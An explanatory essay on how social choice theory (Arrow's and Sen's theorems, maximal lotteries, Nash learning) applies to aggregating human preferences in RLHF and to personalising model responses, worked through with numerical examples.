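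The developer then looks for the policy whose worst win rate against any rival is as high as possible. When both sides use such a policy, neither can gain by changing, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues note that for one prompt with a finite list of responses, this policy is the maximal lottery, provided there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. A margin is twice the win rate minus one, so the game has the same solution whether it is scored by margin or by win rate. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that an indifferent annotator should count as half a vote for each response. The labels need no adjustment for this if indifferent annotators choose at random.

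In practice, the model competes against a version of itself. It writes one response, and a blend of the current policy and the reference model writes another. The preference model estimates the chance that the first response is better, and training uses this estimate where ordinary RLHF would use a reward. With a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the reference model, the equilibrium policy satisfies

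probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × e^(P(y over the policy) / τ)

where P(y over the policy) is the chance that a random person prefers y to a response drawn from the policy itself. Ordinary RLHF has a similar formula, but its rewards stay fixed while the policy changes. Here, if the model starts giving the balanced response too often, Yes wins more of its comparisons, and training shifts probability towards Yes. If Yes then becomes too common, No starts to win. The policy settles where these pressures balance.

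Munos and colleagues tried the method on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred the summaries from their best version to those from ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. They say the experiment was meant to show that the method works in practice, and that a fair comparison would need more testing.

### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name its favourite colour. For each experiment, they invented a population of voters and generated 2,048 pairwise choices. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method related to Nash learning.

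| Voters | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rank red, green, blue; 3 rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same voters without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| 3 whose rankings form a cycle | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first population, three of the five voters rank blue first, but red has 7 Borda points to blue's 6. RLHF followed the Borda count, so adding green, which no voter ranks first, changed its answer from blue to red.

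The results agree with the theory, but they come from artificial voters and one-word answers. The self-play method also had advantages over RLHF. It used the percentages in the dataset directly, while RLHF had to learn a reward model, and a tenth of each self-play training batch was an even sample of the three colours.

The third result also depends on the researchers' decision to remove the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a perfect cycle all three colours should have equal rewards, so RLHF with a penalty would have roughly kept the reference model's probabilities. Without one, a small accidental difference in the learned rewards made green the only answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that a penalty reduces this problem, but object that it does so by keeping the model close to an unaligned one.

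### How the lottery avoids Arrow's theorem

Arrow suggested in 1951 that allowing probability distributions, or lotteries, as alternatives might resolve his paradox. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017, published in *Econometrica* in 2020), Brandl and Brandt worked out conditions under which it does. In their framework, a rule turns people's preferences over lotteries into a collective preference over lotteries. They keep independence, use a slightly stronger Pareto condition and replace non-dictatorship with anonymity, which is more demanding. They also assume that preferences are continuous and convex, along with a technical symmetry condition. Roughly, continuity means that small changes don't reverse a strict preference, and convexity means that mixing two lotteries that are both better than a third gives a lottery that is also better than the third.

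They prove that exactly one rule meets these conditions when there are at least five alternatives. The rule ranks one lottery above another when the first has a positive expected margin over the second. Lotteries that no other lottery beats under this rule are called maximal lotteries.

The rule gives up Arrow's requirement that collective preferences be transitive. In Mishra's profile, the group's preferences between single responses still form a cycle. But there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats, so the group can choose without an ordering. Brandl and Brandt argue that this is all a rational choice needs. Their rule also chooses consistently from different menus, in that a chosen lottery remains a best choice if the developer removes responses it gives zero probability.

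They also give up part of unrestricted domain. People can rank the responses in any order, but that order must determine how they rank lotteries. Each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the response she likes better. An annotator who ranks a above b above c must then be indifferent between getting b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. This holds even if b is nearly as good as a and c is far worse, so the framework can't represent strength of preference.

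Even one annotator's preferences over lotteries can form a cycle. Suppose she ranks four responses a, b, c, d, and consider these lotteries:

- The first always gives c.
- The second gives a 40% of the time and d 60% of the time.
- The third gives b 60% of the time and d 40% of the time.

The first lottery produces a better response than the second 60% of the time. The second does better than the third 40% of the time and worse 36% of the time, and they tie otherwise. The third does better than the first 60% of the time, so the comparisons form a cycle. Brandl and Brandt show that the impossibility returns if individuals' preferences over lotteries must be transitive.

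Independence also offers less protection than a developer might expect. If the 45% group in Mishra's profile moves No from second place to last, Yes beats both rivals and gets all the probability. The balanced response falls from 40% to zero, although no annotator has changed how they rank it against Yes. Brandl and Brandt's condition allows this because it applies to society's preference between the two responses, which favours Yes in both cases, and not to how often the model gives each one. Removing No from Mishra's profile would also raise Yes from 50% to 100%, whereas removing green in the colour experiment had no effect because the lottery never chose green.

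### Near-duplicates and small changes in opinion

Under maximal lotteries, adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses. If the pool contains three identical versions of the balanced response instead of one, they share its 40%, and Yes and No keep their 50% and 10%. Under ordinary RLHF, the two extra copies would move Yes from below No to above it. Brandl and Brandt (2026) discuss a related characterisation of the rule in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. One of its two conditions prevents anyone from changing the result by adding very similar alternatives.

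But Halpern and colleagues report that near-copies can affect the lottery no matter how close they are to the original. Suppose Yes beats the balanced response by 50.1% to 49.9% and gets all the probability. A slightly better wording of the balanced response might beat both by the same narrow margin, and the lottery would then give it all the probability instead.

Munos and colleagues argue that small changes in the population change their method's output only slightly. In their example, three types of people, making up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, have preferences that form a cycle. The equilibrium gives the three responses in those same proportions. RLHF without a penalty picks a single response and can switch to another when the proportions change slightly.

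That holds for their example because the majorities are large. If three responses beat each other in a cycle by 2 percentage points each, the lottery picks each one a third of the time. If four annotators in a hundred then switch sides on one pair, raising the margin to 10 points, the lottery picks the third response 71% of the time. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in lotteries over AI models and proposes choosing the lottery that does best in the worst case across a range of plausible populations.

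### The randomness of an ordinary RLHF policy

A model trained by ordinary RLHF also gives different answers to the same prompt, but for a different reason. Its probabilities depend on the reference model, the rewards and β, the setting that determines how far training can move the policy. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability, Mishra's profile produces these policies:

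| Method | Yes | Balanced | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 3 | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| RLHF, β = 10 | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| A random annotator's first choice | 30% | 45% | 25% |

Under RLHF, the balanced response is always ahead because it has the highest reward, and the variety disappears as β grows. The maximal lottery, by contrast, would still be random if training continued indefinitely. The variety under RLHF is left over from the reference model and doesn't come from a conflict between majorities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues liken a model without RLHF to one that follows a random person, where the "voters" are the people who wrote its training text and those who wrote more have more influence.

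This difference affects how a developer can use the model. Some applications always return the model's most likely answer. Under RLHF, that is the response with the highest reward, at least when the reference model gives the responses equal probability. Under the maximal lottery, the most likely answer would be Yes, so everyone would get a response that 70% of annotators rank below No.

### When chance is a reasonable way to choose

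The case for a lottery is strongest when several answers are defensible and majorities form a cycle. If the model always gives the same response, some majority will prefer a different one, while a lottery gives each response a share of the answers. Because the model answers so often, those shares will be close to the lottery's probabilities. Out of a million people who ask about meat, about 500,000 will get the Yes response, 400,000 the balanced one and 100,000 the No response.

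Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority views, particularly on questions of opinion. They prove that Nash learning without a penalty mixes responses if and only if no response beats all the others, and that it mixes at least three if there are no ties. But this does little to protect most minorities. If the only options are Yes and the balanced response, and 55% of annotators prefer Yes, the lottery always gives Yes. A developer who wanted each view to appear in proportion to its support would do better to follow a random annotator.

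Maximal lotteries also have a welfare guarantee. *Distortion* is the ratio of the highest achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion among methods that use only pairwise comparisons, and that ordinary RLHF can do much worse. The guarantee concerns average welfare, so it doesn't ensure that any particular person is treated well.

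For questions of fact, the lottery can be a bad choice. Suppose Mishra's profile describes annotators ranking three medical answers by accuracy. Condorcet's method, which selects the ranking most likely to be true, puts answer a last, but the maximal lottery would give answer a to half of all patients. If one answer is probably the most accurate, the developer should give it every time.

Lotteries are also a poor fit for refusals, because a user can repeat the request. If a lottery gives dangerous instructions 10% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting them at least once. The lottery also doesn't reflect strength of preference, so it can't account for how much worse a dangerous answer is than an unhelpful one.

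Even on a contested question, two students who ask about meat in the same words may get opposite arguments without knowing it. The difference is due to chance, whereas with responses fitted to the user it would reflect something about the students. Both students had the same chances beforehand, which is a kind of equal treatment, but a student who wanted to understand the debate might reasonably prefer the balanced response to a 50% chance of being told that eating meat is wrong.

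## Giving different users different responses

A developer that knows something about each user can use that to choose a response instead of choosing at random. It could give the Yes response about eating meat to users who want to read the case against meat, and the balanced response to users who want an overview.

### When every user gets a favourite

Suppose a model has three users whose rankings follow Mishra's profile. Ann ranks the responses Yes, balanced, No. Ben ranks them balanced, No, Yes, and Carla ranks them No, Yes, balanced. If all three must get the same response, their majority preferences form a cycle.

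Suppose the developer can now choose an assignment, which lists the response each user gets. Three users and three responses make 27 possible assignments. Suppose also that preferences are self-regarding, meaning each user cares only about the response they receive, and that no response affects anyone except its reader. The developer can then give Ann the Yes response, Ben the balanced one and Carla the No response. Nobody prefers any of the other 26 assignments, so the developer doesn't need a vote to choose.

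This rule treats users alike, since Ann and Ben would swap responses if they swapped tastes. It also gives nobody a reason to lie, because a user who names a false favourite gets a response she likes less. Pooled ratings, however, can reward lying. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 when two others rate it 6. If the developer averages the ratings, the evaluator can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0.

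The rule works because responses, unlike parking spaces, aren't scarce. A developer can send the same response to any number of people.

### Ranking every assignment

Arrow asked for a complete social ordering, which in this example would rank all 27 assignments. His original theorem doesn't apply directly, because self-regarding preferences violate unrestricted domain: Ann must be indifferent between any two assignments that give her the same response. But *Arrovian theorems with private alternatives domains and selfish individuals* (Bordes and Le Breton, 1989) proves a version for such preferences. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) explains that version and surveys what happens to Arrow's theorem under the assumptions economists usually make.

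Applied to responses, the theorem assumes that the developer can combine any response for one user with any response for another. It also assumes that preferences are self-regarding and that one user's tastes don't restrict another's. Finally, each user's possible rankings of her own responses must be varied enough. Call a pair of responses open if the user could rank it in more than one way, and call three responses free if she could rank them in any way at all, including ties. The exact requirements are:

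- There are at least two open pairs, and a chain of pairs connects any two of them. Neighbouring pairs in the chain share one response, and the three responses in them are free.
- For every open pair, there are two further responses such that any three of the four are free.
- If a user is certain to prefer x to y, there is some response z that she could rank between them, and she could also rank z differently against each of them.

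When all three requirements hold, any rule that produces a social ordering and satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator. Users who might rank four or more responses in any order meet these requirements, so the theorem covers many prompts. It doesn't cover the example with three responses, because the second requirement needs a fourth, but adding a refusal to the list would provide one.

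The proof uses Arrow's original theorem as a building block. Take three assignments in which nobody gets the same response twice:

| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment 1 | Yes | Balanced | No |
| Assignment 2 | Balanced | No | Yes |
| Assignment 3 | No | Yes | Balanced |

Each user could rank her own three responses in any order, so she could also rank the three assignments in any order. By Arrow's theorem, one user is then a dictator over these three assignments. If another such set shares two assignments with this one, it must have the same dictator, because two different dictators could disagree about the shared assignments. Chains of overlapping sets show that the same user is the dictator over every pair of assignments that differ in every user's response.

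Suppose that person is Ann. Some pairs of assignments give Ben the same response, so the chains don't cover them. To compare the two assignments in such a pair, we can insert a third that changes Ben's response and gives Ann a response she ranks between the two she gets in the pair. Ann's preference decides both new comparisons and therefore, by transitivity, the original one.

The resulting social ordering is absurd. Even with a million users, it must rank an assignment that gives Ann her favourite response and everyone else their least favourite above one that gives Ann her second choice and everyone else their favourite. Adding users doesn't change whether a rule without a dictator is possible. *Characterization of the Private Alternatives Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions* (Kalai and Ritz, 1980) showed that a family of self-regarding preferences allows such a rule for two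 people if and only if it allows one for any given larger number.

The third requirement rules out some exceptions, but they are of little practical use. Suppose a user might receive a blank reply, which everyone is certain to rank last. No response can then be open against the blank, so the requirement fails. Le Breton and Weymark describe a rule for this situation, which Kim Border devised in 1983 for people who might receive no goods at all. With Ann and Ben as the only users, it ranks assignments in this order: both get a real response, only Ann does, only Ben does, neither does. If only one gets a real response, the rule follows that person's preferences. Ben isn't quite a dictator, because he loses when the choice is between a blank for him and a blank for Ann, but he decides every comparison between assignments without blanks. Le Breton and Weymark conclude that restricting people's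 preferences in this way isn't a satisfactory escape from Arrow's theorem.

### Choosing without a ranking

A developer that can give every user their favourite response doesn't need to know how the other assignments of responses to users compare. It can use an incomplete ranking, which puts one assignment above another only if the first is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This leaves most pairs of assignments unranked, but if every user has a single favourite, the assignment of favourites ranks above all the others. The ranking also satisfies weak Pareto and independence and has no dictator, so completeness is the only one of Arrow's conditions it fails.

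The same impossibility holds when the choice is difficult. Le Breton and Weymark report a theorem about sharing out objects, such as parking spaces or rooms in a college, when each person gets exactly one. With four or more people and as many different objects, any social ordering of the possible allocations that satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator. If several people want the same room, somebody has to be disappointed, whereas nobody has to be when each user can get a different response. The lack of an acceptable ordering is therefore a poor guide to whether people's preferences conflict.

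Arrow's conditions also give an odd result if they apply to the choice itself. Le Breton and Weymark define a dictator over choices as someone who always ranks the chosen alternatives among the best available. When every user gets her favourite response, every user fits this definition, so the rule violates non-dictatorship even though no user imposes anything on anyone else.

The difficulty returns when some users cannot get the response they prefer. A developer might be unable to afford a separate model for everyone, or might have good reasons to withhold a response that a user wants. It then has to choose between assignments of responses that disappoint different people.

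### A few models for many users

Mishra recommends a family of models for particular tasks or groups, as a middle ground between one model for everybody and one for each person. Even two models can help a lot. Suppose the users divide as in Mishra's profile, with 30% sharing Ann's ranking, 45% Ben's and 25% Carla's. The developer can offer two models that give different responses and let each user pick the one she prefers.

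| Models offered | 30% group gets | 45% group gets | 25% group gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and balanced | First choice | First choice | Second choice |
| Balanced and No | Second choice | First choice | First choice |
| Yes and No | First choice | Second choice | First choice |

Any single model would give some group its last choice, but here no group gets its last choice. The majority cycle also disappears, because offering Yes and balanced beats offering balanced and No by 30% to 25%, with 45% indifferent, and beats offering Yes and No by 45% to 25%.

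This success depends on the number of groups. Suppose a fourth group, with 40% of users, wants a refusal and doesn't care which of the other responses it gets. The original three groups have 20% each and rank a refusal last. One of the two models will then serve the fourth group, and the original three groups' preferences will again form a cycle over how the second model should respond.

People in a group may also agree on one topic but disagree on others. Mishra gives the example of a teaching assistant trained to avoid language that a group of users considers racist. He warns that this group can't expect the model to suit it on gender, nationality or politics unless training covered those topics too. If the members disagree about politics, the developer needs a way to combine their views, just as it did for the whole population. Smaller groups reduce such disagreements, but any group of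 two or more people could still have some.

Conitzer and colleagues consider two ways to form the groups. A developer could fix them in advance, for example by building a model for each country from its own citizens' feedback. Or it could collect everyone's feedback first and then group people whose views are similar. The second method seems more likely to produce groups whose members agree, since people in one country can have very different opinions about eating meat. Conitzer and colleagues also imagine that users who feel badly served could pool their resources to build their own system.

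Conitzer and colleagues see several drawbacks to building separate systems, which may divide people unnecessarily. Some institutions need a single system, and they think that if the US federal government adopted two for its citizens, it would in effect be splitting the country. Systems with different goals might also come into conflict when they interact, so Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it may be best to avoid building competing AIs, if possible. The risk of conflict is much more serious for systems that negotiate or act on people's behalf than for a chatbot that gives two readers different essays about meat.

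### Reward models for individual users

One model can also give different users different responses if its reward depends on who is asking. Conitzer and colleagues describe a reward model that predicts how a person would rate a response, given the prompt and a list of facts about that person. They propose simulating the ratings of a representative sample of people and combining them into one collective rating, though they don't settle on a rule for combining them. A developer could instead use only the prediction for the current user, making the same network a personalised reward model.

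Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, group people into types, because a developer rarely has enough data to learn each person's rewards separately. In one of their examples, three equally common types want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
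| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Direct preference optimisation, like ordinary RLHF, ranks responses by their Borda scores if it has enough data. It therefore prefers the medium summary, which beats each of the others by about 50.3% to 49.7% and gives everyone a reward of 1. The best single length would raise the average reward to 1.33, but giving each type of user their favourite would raise it to 3. Most of the possible gain in this example comes from personalising.

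Those rewards are invented, but Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score although no group liked it best, so a single answer can be no group's favourite even when the opinions are real. However, respondents described their plans for buying a car, not the responses they want from a model, so the survey can't show how much users would gain from personalisation. Wojtowicz and colleagues' estimates are more relevant to that question, because in their data a single model left some people worse off than coin tosses would.

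Developers can't use anonymous comparisons to learn what each type of person wants. Suppose 70% of people prefer the Yes response to the balanced one by 1 unit of reward, and 30% prefer the balanced one by 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 52.6% of labels will favour Yes, although the average reward favours the balanced response by 0.2. If everyone instead preferred Yes by about 0.1, the labels would split the same way, but the average reward would favour Yes. Shirali and colleagues prove that no amount of anonymous data can solve this problem in general.

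If a developer knows which labels come from the same person, two labels from each annotator are enough to estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct for it. If every type of annotator labels every comparison, a method from Shirali and colleagues finds the policy with the highest average reward without training a reward model. But it has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree, and they prove that no method of that kind can use those comparisons. To use them, the developer must train individualised reward models, which are expensive to train and store. A developer may therefore need individualised models even to find the best single policy, and once it has them, it could give users different responses.

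### Annotators who judge for strangers and users who rate their own responses

Shirali and colleagues assume that annotators belong to the same types as users and that their choices reveal what their type wants. This assumption fits users who rate answers to their own requests, like the ChatGPT users in Lambert's example. It fits hired annotators less well, because their labels may reflect the developer's instructions or a guess about what most readers would like. If a developer used such labels to personalise responses, users might get what an annotator like them thought other people wanted.

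Disagreement among users also differs from disagreement among annotators. If 70% of users prefer the balanced response for themselves and 30% prefer Yes, everyone can be right, and the developer can satisfy them all by giving each user the response they prefer. If 70% of annotators think the balanced response is better for an unknown reader and 30% think Yes is, they disagree about what the same person should get. Sending each annotator her preferred response wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because none of them is the reader.

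Annotators still have some advantages over users. Ben knows whether he enjoyed a summary, but he can't tell whether it was accurate unless he has read the original. He may also give a high rating to a response that hurts somebody else. A developer can give annotators the original document and tell them to consider other people. User ratings are therefore a better guide to tone and length. The choice of a safe medication dose shouldn't depend on either group's tastes.

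### What users can't choose for themselves

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment, which are easy to confuse when responses are personalised. Direct alignment means getting an AI system to pursue its operator's goals. Social alignment also takes account of the system's effects on other people. A social network that maximises user engagement may be directly aligned with its owner and still increase political polarisation. If the user counts as the operator, a model that gives each user their favourite response is directly aligned with all of them, but it may not be socially aligned.

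In a student essay, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Aashish Reddy argues for concentrating on direct alignment. He reads Mishra as showing that society's preferences can't be combined into a full set of instructions, and he concludes that individually tailored systems should serve different users within existing liberal institutions. He adds that these systems should limit their side effects on others. This brings back much of the problem of combining preferences, because somebody has to decide which side effects matter and how much users must give up to prevent them, and the people affected often aren't the ones using the system.

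As Reddy reports, Korinek and Balwit don't think Arrow's theorem is a reason to abandon social alignment. They suggest following an incomplete ranking made up of widely shared preferences, such as avoiding deaths and harmful discrimination, and relying on fundamental rights where society really disagrees. Reddy objects that Sen's theorem makes rights hard to combine with the Pareto condition. An incomplete ranking was all the developer needed when every user could get a favourite response. It is less useful here because it leaves the options unranked in the hard cases.

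Ritz (1985) studied alternatives that have a common component, which affects everybody, and a private component for each person. This describes a personalised model well: the common component might be the rule about dangerous requests, and the private component might be the length and tone of each user's responses. If there are at least three possible rules and people might rank them in any order, Arrow's theorem applies to the common component, even if users can choose their own tone.

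Refusals belong in the common part because a user who asks for dangerous instructions usually likes a refusal least. If the model gave every user their favourite response, it would rarely refuse such requests. Someone else has to set the standard for refusing, whether the developer, a legislature or a representative group of annotators. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment requires enforcing existing norms on developers and operators, as well as designing new norms that apply directly to AI systems.

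A response can affect people other than the user without being dangerous. If Ann only reads arguments against eating meat and Carla only reads arguments for it, both may vote on farming laws with a poor understanding of the other side. Ben might therefore want all voters to receive the balanced response, even those who would enjoy a one-sided essay more. Because his preference isn't self-regarding, he can object to an assignment that gives every user, including him, the response they most enjoy.

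The limits on personalisation are also a shared decision. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes, but people will disagree about which cases those are. If the options run along a line from no personalisation to complete freedom, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting works. Le Breton and Weymark describe a family of rules that adds fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones. Suppose five people choose a level of freedom from 0 to 10, and their favourites are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Majority voting would choose the middle favourite, 6. A developer that wanted to favour caution could add four phantom votes for 0, which would move the middle of the nine votes to 2. The real voters still outnumber the phantoms, so if they all prefer one option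 to another, the rule ranks that option higher. These rules treat the real voters alike and satisfy all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

However, the possible limits on personalisation may not all fall along a single line. Some people might let users control the model's tone and politics but not its safety rules, while others might let them control its tone and safety rules but not its politics. Le Breton and Weymark report that when options differ in more than one way, some version of Arrow's theorem usually holds.

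The developer doesn't yet know what new users want, so all new users get the same default response. Shirali and colleagues recommend the response with the highest average reward across types, for a good technical reason. Labels show only the differences between rewards, so subtracting 10 from all of type A's rewards in the summary example wouldn't change A's predicted choices. But a rule that tried to help the worst-off type would switch from the medium summary to the long one, because A would now appear to be worst off whatever the developer chose. Ranking the responses by average reward would still give the same order. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical assumptions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem.

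For a single new user, the average reward is the developer's best guess at how much that user will like the response. But a default keeps affecting anyone who never changes it. In the example, short and long summaries tie for the highest average. If the developer chose long ones, type A users would be delighted, while types B and C would get a reward of 0. Asking new users what length they prefer would fix this for everyone who answers, but those who don't would still share a single outcome chosen by the developer.

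## Sen's theorem when annotators judge what other people receive

When each user can get a different response, some choices concern only one person. If Ann asks for shorter summaries, nobody else's summaries change. Under Sen's theorem, no rule can let two people each make one such choice, respect every unanimous preference and always find a best available outcome, whatever rankings people have. Mishra takes this to mean that a democratic form of RLHF can't let more than one annotator build private ethical preferences into a model. The theorem is sound, but his example doesn't illustrate it.

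### Mishra's three statements

In the example, two annotators rank three statements that a model might make about a political party, X. Statement 1 is that X is fascist, statement 2 is that it isn't, and statement 3 is that X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description. Annotator A strongly opposes X but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias, and ranks the statements 3, 1, 2. Annotator B doesn't mind revealing political beliefs and ranks them 2, 3, 1.

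Mishra argues that liberal values put statement 3 above statement 1, because nobody should force A to take sides, and statement 2 above statement 3, because B feels strongly about it. He concludes that these choices are inconsistent with the Pareto condition. Comparing the statements in pairs shows that they aren't:

| Pair | A prefers | B prefers | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|---|
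| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3, by Pareto and by the protected choice |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 2, by B's protected choice |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | Nothing |

The ranking 2, 3, 1 meets every requirement, so the model can make statement 2 without violating anything. Mishra writes that following only one annotator would break the Pareto condition. But 2, 3, 1 is B's own ranking, and it puts statement 3 above statement 1, as both annotators want. (His text gives B the deciding voice on statements 1 and 3 as well, presumably by mistake. This doesn't affect the result, because A and B agree about that pair.)

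The same two rankings do produce a contradiction if A decides between statements 1 and 2 instead. A then puts 1 above 2, B puts 2 above 3, and both put 3 above 1. However, it is hard to see why A or B should get to decide either pair. Mishra says that a protected pair should differ only in features private to one person, and repeats Sen's example of the colour of someone's walls. A statement about a political party that a model gives to all its users isn't private to anyone.

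If a model gives every user the same response, any change to that response affects everyone, so no two alternatives differ only in one person's private matters. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism, which gives people the final say over such differences, then has nothing to apply to. Giving users separate responses makes it easier to satisfy people with different tastes, but it also creates the private choices that Sen's theorem is about.

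### An explicit story for one of two users

A working example needs outcomes that differ in who receives something. Suppose a model can show an explicit story to Paul, to Lena or to nobody. Paul most wants nobody to see it, but would rather see it himself than have Lena see it. Lena most wants Paul to see it, because she thinks he is too easily shocked, and would rather see it herself than have nobody see it. These are the rankings of the prude and the lewd man, respectively, in Sen's example of the novel.

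Each of them has one protected choice:

- Paul decides between seeing the story himself and nobody seeing it, so "nobody" ranks above "Paul".
- Lena decides between seeing it herself and nobody seeing it, so "Lena" ranks above "nobody".
- Both would rather Paul saw it than Lena, so the Pareto condition ranks "Paul" above "Lena".

Every outcome now has another ranked above it, so no choice satisfies all the conditions.

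There are 36 ways for two people to rank three outcomes without ties, and only two of them produce a cycle with these protected choices. These are the combination above and its mirror image, in which Paul and Lena swap attitudes.

With both the novel and the story, the conflict arises because each person cares about what the other sees. If each cared only about what they saw themselves, showing the story to Lena alone would suit them both.

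Reddy accepts Mishra's argument and infers that a system can't respect several people's harmless preferences about private matters while satisfying Pareto. But a system can do both if the preferences are self-regarding and each person gets a separate response. His remedy, a system tailored to each user, also wouldn't resolve the conflict between Paul and Lena, because each has views about what the other's system should do.

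### When a judgement becomes a decision for someone else

Stanford's textbook gives examples of nosy preferences about AI, including not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb, not wanting someone else's personal data disclosed, and preferring that AI systems not deceive their users. By this standard, most labels that developers buy from hired annotators express nosy preferences, if they express preferences at all, because somebody else will read the responses.

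The reply that annotators aren't like voters, because they judge what other people should receive, may strengthen the case for applying Sen's theorem. It gives some reason to doubt that developers owe annotators the fairness described by Arrow's conditions, but views about what other people should receive also produced the conflict between Paul and Lena.

The critic can answer that judging quality isn't claiming to decide for someone else. An annotator who prefers a tamer story to the explicit one may mean only that it is better written, just as a reviewer can think a novel is bad without wanting bookshops to stop selling it. Whether this answer succeeds depends partly on whether the developer asks the annotator "Which story is better written?", which calls for an assessment, or "Which response should the model give?", which calls for a choice on the reader's behalf. In training, however,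 either label raises the reward of the preferred response for everybody who sends that prompt, so an annotator who never claimed the right to decide for others may end up doing so.

Even so, the answer weakens the case for the Pareto condition. If labels are judgements of quality, annotators' agreement is evidence that one story is better than another, but little reason for the developer to override Lena's choice of what to read. The developer can follow unanimous labels on other matters and leave this choice to her. The contradiction is harder to avoid if annotators have authority over how the model behaves, because their unanimous decisions are then supposed to be binding.

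Sen's theorem also assumes that the people with protected choices are among those whose agreement counts. This is reasonable for Mishra's annotators, who represent the users, but hired annotators may be a separate group. If they all think the model should refuse to show Lena the story, and she wants to see it, the developer must side with her or with them. This conflict involves only one protected choice, so it doesn't depend on Sen's theorem. It is also less puzzling than Sen's, because much of the Pareto condition's appeal is that nobody objects, and Lena does.

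Another reason ordinary labels may not reveal a conflict like Sen's is that annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. They can say whether the model should show Lena the story when she asks for one, and separately whether it should show it to Paul. If Paul and Lena were the annotators, Paul would choose "don't show it" both times and Lena would choose "show it" both times, so the developer would see only disagreement. They agree only that it is better for Paul to see the story than for Lena to, but this preference compares different recipients, so it wouldn't appear in the data. A developer that let each of them decide whether to see the story would violate a unanimous preference without knowing it existed.

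### Content moderation and refusals

Stanford's textbook suggests that when people have nosy preferences about how an AI system behaves, it may be impossible to respect both individual autonomy and collective efficiency. It says content moderation decisions often involve this tension, as when one user wants free expression and another wants a safe environment.

The disagreement in that example isn't enough for Sen's conflict. If Lena wants a post to stay up and Paul wants it taken down, they share no preference for the Pareto condition to enforce. Sen's conflict arises only when people agree on a change that would undo the combined result of their protected choices. Moderators may face many hard disputes between users without encountering this conflict.

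The textbook also distinguishes a nosy person, who cares about other people's choices for his own sake, from a paternalist, who overrides their choices for their sake. It nevertheless lists paternalism among nosy preferences. Its example is a model that refuses to explain how to synthesise drugs. The refusal is paternalistic if it is meant to protect the user and nosy if it is meant to protect others, and in practice it is often meant to protect both.

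Sen's theorem uses only people's rankings, so the cycle arises whether Paul wants to spare Lena an unpleasant experience or just dislikes the thought of her reading the story. But motives matter to a developer deciding when a model should refuse. The textbook recommends that paternalistic systems tell users when they are overriding a preference and let users insist on their original choice. A model could follow this advice by warning Lena about the story and then showing it to her if she still wants it. A refusal to give bomb-making instructions protects other people, so letting the user override it would defeat its purpose.

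### Rights that people can waive

Gibbard pointed out in 1974 that rights can conflict with each other even without the Pareto condition. Suppose Paul and Lena each choose whether their own model writes in a formal or a casual tone. Paul wants the same tone as Lena, and Lena wants a different tone from Paul. If both models are formal, Lena prefers to switch hers to casual. Paul then prefers to switch his to casual, Lena prefers to switch hers back to formal, and Paul prefers to do the same. If each person's preference about their own model's tone must prevail, none of the four combinations is allowed.

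This should rarely be a problem for a developer, since few users care whether a stranger's settings match their own. The developer can also avoid it by protecting only preferences that don't depend on what other people choose. But this restriction doesn't prevent Sen's conflict, because Paul may prefer not to see the story whether or not Lena sees it.

Gibbard's solution was to let people lose a right when using it would do them no good. Karni (1976) sets out the rule in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. A person with a right to x over y loses that right if a chain of steps leads from x to a third outcome, z, that the person likes no better than y. Each step must be one that everybody prefers, or one that somebody else has a right to make and wants to make.

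In Gibbard's illustration, Edwin would rather stay single than marry Angelina, but he would rather marry her than see her marry a judge. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin and would otherwise marry the judge, who is willing. If Edwin insists on staying single, Angelina will marry the judge, which is the outcome Edwin likes least. The rule therefore waives his right to refuse, and he marries Angelina.

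Paul is in Edwin's position. If he insists on not seeing the story, Lena will use her right to see it, which he likes even less than seeing it himself. The rule waives his right and shows him the story. It satisfies the Pareto condition by giving an explicit story to someone whose first choice was that nobody see it.

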